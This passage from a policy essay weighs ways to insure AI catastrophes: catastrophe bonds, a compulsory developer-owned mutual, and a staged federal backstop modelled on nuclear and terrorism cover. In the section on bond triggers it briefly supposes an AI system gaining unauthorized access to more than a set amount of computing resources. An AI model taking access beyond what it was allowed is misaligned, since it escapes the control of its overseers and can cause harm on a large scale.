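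The programme lowers the price of cover in the places terrorists are most likely to attack. A shop in rural Nebraska pays the same percentage surcharge as the owner of a Manhattan skyscraper, so low-risk businesses help to pay for high-risk ones. The surcharge also does not reward the skyscraper's owner for better security. Insurers still have some reason to reward better security, because they bear the deductible and a fifth of losses beyond that. CSIS notes that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats the programme as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has weakened incentives to reduce risk.

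Britain charges insurers in advance for backing terrorism cover. Insurers pay premiums to Pool Re, a reinsurer they founded in 1993 after IRA bombings in London, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for its guarantee. The premiums build a fund before an attack, but the government still has to judge what its guarantee is worth.

### Following the money through a catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond has the money ready before the disaster happens. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of hurricane cover for three years:

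1. The insurer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that holds the money.
2. Investors buy $100 million of bonds from the vehicle, which puts their money into safe assets such as Treasury bills.
3. The insurer pays a premium of, say, $8 million a year. The vehicle passes this to the investors, along with the interest on the bills.
4. If no hurricane meets the bond's conditions, the investors get their $100 million back after three years. They have also earned $24 million in premiums.
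5. If a hurricane meets the conditions, the vehicle pays the insurer up to $100 million and the investors lose that amount.

The insurer does not have to worry that investors will fail to pay, because the vehicle already holds their money. But a bond costs more than ordinary insurance because it sets aside a full dollar for each dollar of cover, while an ordinary insurer can use the same capital to back many policies.

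A bond's conditions for payment are called its trigger, and choosing them badly can leave the buyer without money after a disaster. Jamaica had a $150 million bond whose payout depended on a hurricane's position and air pressure. It paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in 2024 because the pressure was not low enough, but it paid in full after the much stronger Hurricane Melissa in October 2025.

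#### Reti and Weil's bond for AI disasters

In the AI Frontiers article *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue such bonds themselves. They assume investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. To attract buyers, developers would pay that 2% plus another four to six times as much, or 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, partly because governments might make the cover compulsory.

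Developers could afford much more than $10 million a year, which is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue. But at these prices, $10 million would buy a single developer only $71 million to $100 million of cover. If the five developers shared one bond, a single disaster could use up all $500 million. The first bonds would add about as much cover as insurers might already supply, which is far less than a $100 billion catastrophe would cost.

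Reti and Weil also want each developer's payment to depend on an independent index of its safety practices. If the safest developer paid 10% a year and the least safe paid 14%, the difference on $100 million of bonds would be $4 million a year. According to the article, leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so the index would have little effect until the bonds were much larger. The index would also need to predict losses, and no public evidence shows that current AI evaluations can do this.

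#### Choosing the trigger

One of the three bond triggers that Reti and Weil consider is a court award of damages against the developer. This ties the payment closely to actual liability, but victims might wait years for it. Courts took 24 years to resolve the last claims from Three Mile Island, and investors will not want to leave their money in a bond for that long.

A bond could instead pay when a measurable event happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of computing resources. This makes payment faster, but the amount may not match the harm. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could trigger the bond even though the victim's costs might be small compared with a $500 million payout. A model that gave thousands of businesses bad advice could cause billions of dollars in claims without triggering it. The developer also keeps most of the records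 that would show whether the event happened.

A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but a careless developer would share the cost of its accidents with its competitors. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the investors' money into escrow and a court ruling would release it. That would keep the money safe for victims, but they would still depend on slow courts almost as much.

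#### Could investors price it?

Investors could accept a large error in the 2% estimate. If a payout takes all their money, a payment of 10% a year lets them break even when the yearly chance of a payout is 1 in 10, and a payment of 14% does so when the chance is 1 in 7. The estimate is already pessimistic, since 2% is the top of the 0.1% to 2% range consistent with the evidence on near misses.

The price may be less generous than it looks, because investors would probably lose on the bonds just as their AI shares fell. Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes hardly affect the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but those bets lose money when the shares rise. An investor with $10 million of bonds paying 12% earns $1.2 million a year, but would lose $800,000 on a $2 million bet against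 AI shares if they rose by 40%.

The developer also knows far more about its models than investors do. Investors in hurricane risk can study the same weather records as insurers, but a developer may know about a dangerous test result that nobody else has seen. Investors would probably insist on outside audits before buying.

Reti and Weil say that if bonds fail to sell at plausible prices, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assumed. A failed sale would be weak evidence of that, because investors might also refuse to buy if they disliked the trigger, already owned too many AI shares or could not estimate the odds.

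### Compulsory cover from a mutual

Trout (2024) proposes that the law require developers to buy catastrophe cover. A developer would be strictly liable for catastrophes its models cause, up to a cap set by law, and nobody else would be liable. He thinks a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

He also expects compulsory insurance to counter over-optimism. The developers that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium replaces a distant loss they might ignore with a bill they have to pay now.

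His 2025 article prefers one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, and would limit the duty to insure to catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single compulsory insurer avoids two problems of competition. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research that also helps their rivals, and a developer could leave a demanding insurer for a lenient one, as West Fertilizer did.

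Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner and has no independent reason to challenge that owner. The kind of self-insurance OpenAI has considered would therefore not satisfy the law.

The mutual's strength depends on its members having reason to supervise one another. The nuclear industry shares second-tier costs among 95 reactors, while an AI mutual might have five members. If they shared $20 billion of liability, each would owe up to $4 billion, and so would have a much stronger reason to watch the others than a reactor owner facing a $158 million charge does. But if one member could not pay, a fifth of the money would be missing.

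A serious AI accident might also cut the revenue and share prices of all the developers just when they had to pay for it. The mutual could reduce this danger by collecting some of the money in advance. Its members are also direct competitors, so they may not want its inspectors to share what they learn. US utilities compete much less with one another, and most can discuss safety without revealing details of a product.

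A single insurer also has the power to overcharge. Trout suggests regulating its premiums or relying on mutual ownership, since members would receive any surplus. Neither remedy ensures that premiums are high enough, and five optimistic developers that own their insurer could agree to set them too low. An outside reinsurer that had to bear part of the loss would put some pressure on them to charge enough.

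### A staged federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for AI catastrophes but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and map the losses that insurers exclude. The backstop would follow the nuclear model, with private cover first, then an industry fund and finally public money. CSIS takes the amounts from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

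In 1956, a year before the Price-Anderson Act, US insurers had formed pools and offered $60 million of nuclear cover per site without a federal guarantee, though that was far too little for a major accident. CSIS simplifies this nuclear history when it writes that private insurers were willing to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism only after governments agreed to take the largest losses.

The law would have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. CSIS points to the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024. CSIS wants the law to specify which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and which official certifies the event.

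The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. According to CSIS, they note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a guarantee that never pays out can still do harm by making developers less careful.

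Suppose one developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the industry fund holds $20 billion, to which five members contributed equally. The table divides the expected loss of $100 million a year.

| Who pays | Amount in a catastrophe | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5bn | $0.5m |
| Industry fund | $20bn | $20m |
| Government | $79.5bn | $79.5m |

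A safety measure that halved the chance of this catastrophe would save society $50 million a year. The developer would save only about $2.25 million, even if its insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the premium to match. Apart from protecting its own business, the developer would have no financial reason to spend $5 million on the measure. It would have a strong reason to spend the $5 million if it had no backstop and enough money to pay the whole $100 billion.

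Charging for the backstop would restore part of the incentive. The fair annual fee for the government's share would be $79.5 million if the annual chance of the loss is 1 in 1,000, but $1.59 billion if it is 1 in 50. The government would find it as hard as private underwriters do to choose between those estimates, and developers would lobby for the lower one. Officials who set the fee too low would not lose their own money, as a private insurer eventually would.

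Harm to people in other countries is another gap in coverage. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that victims may not know which country's courts can hear their case, and that compensation standards vary widely. For launches, a treaty makes the United States answerable to foreign victims. An international nuclear convention provides up to about $57 million in additional compensation after a US accident. No comparable treaty covers AI, so a US backstop might pay American victims but not people abroad harmed by the same model.

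Tran also questions why the public should cover losses from a private technology that, unlike vaccines, may not provide a clear public good. This objection is strongest when the government guarantee is free. If developers pay a realistic fee and taxpayers can recover their money after a loss, the guarantee is more like a loan.

### Losses that no fund could pay

All these arrangements depend on enough people, companies and governments surviving with enough money to pay for the losses that insurers don't cover. A catastrophe that caused $10 trillion of damage would exceed the annual spending of the US government. If an accident killed most of the people it affected, money could not compensate those killed.

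A developer can still pay for such a risk in advance. In a second 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed that the government charge developers a compulsory fee for indemnity, base it on experts' estimates of the danger and spend the money on safety research. The fee could therefore reduce the chance of a catastrophe even if no later payment could repair the harm.

The experts would have to estimate very small probabilities without any past cases. If a $10 trillion loss has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the fair fee is $1 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 1 million, the fee is $10 million. When experts disagree that widely, a fee in the middle, such as $100 million, could be a tenth of what the risk justifies or ten times as much. If the government suspects the higher estimate is right, it has reason to restrict the activity as well as charge for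 it.
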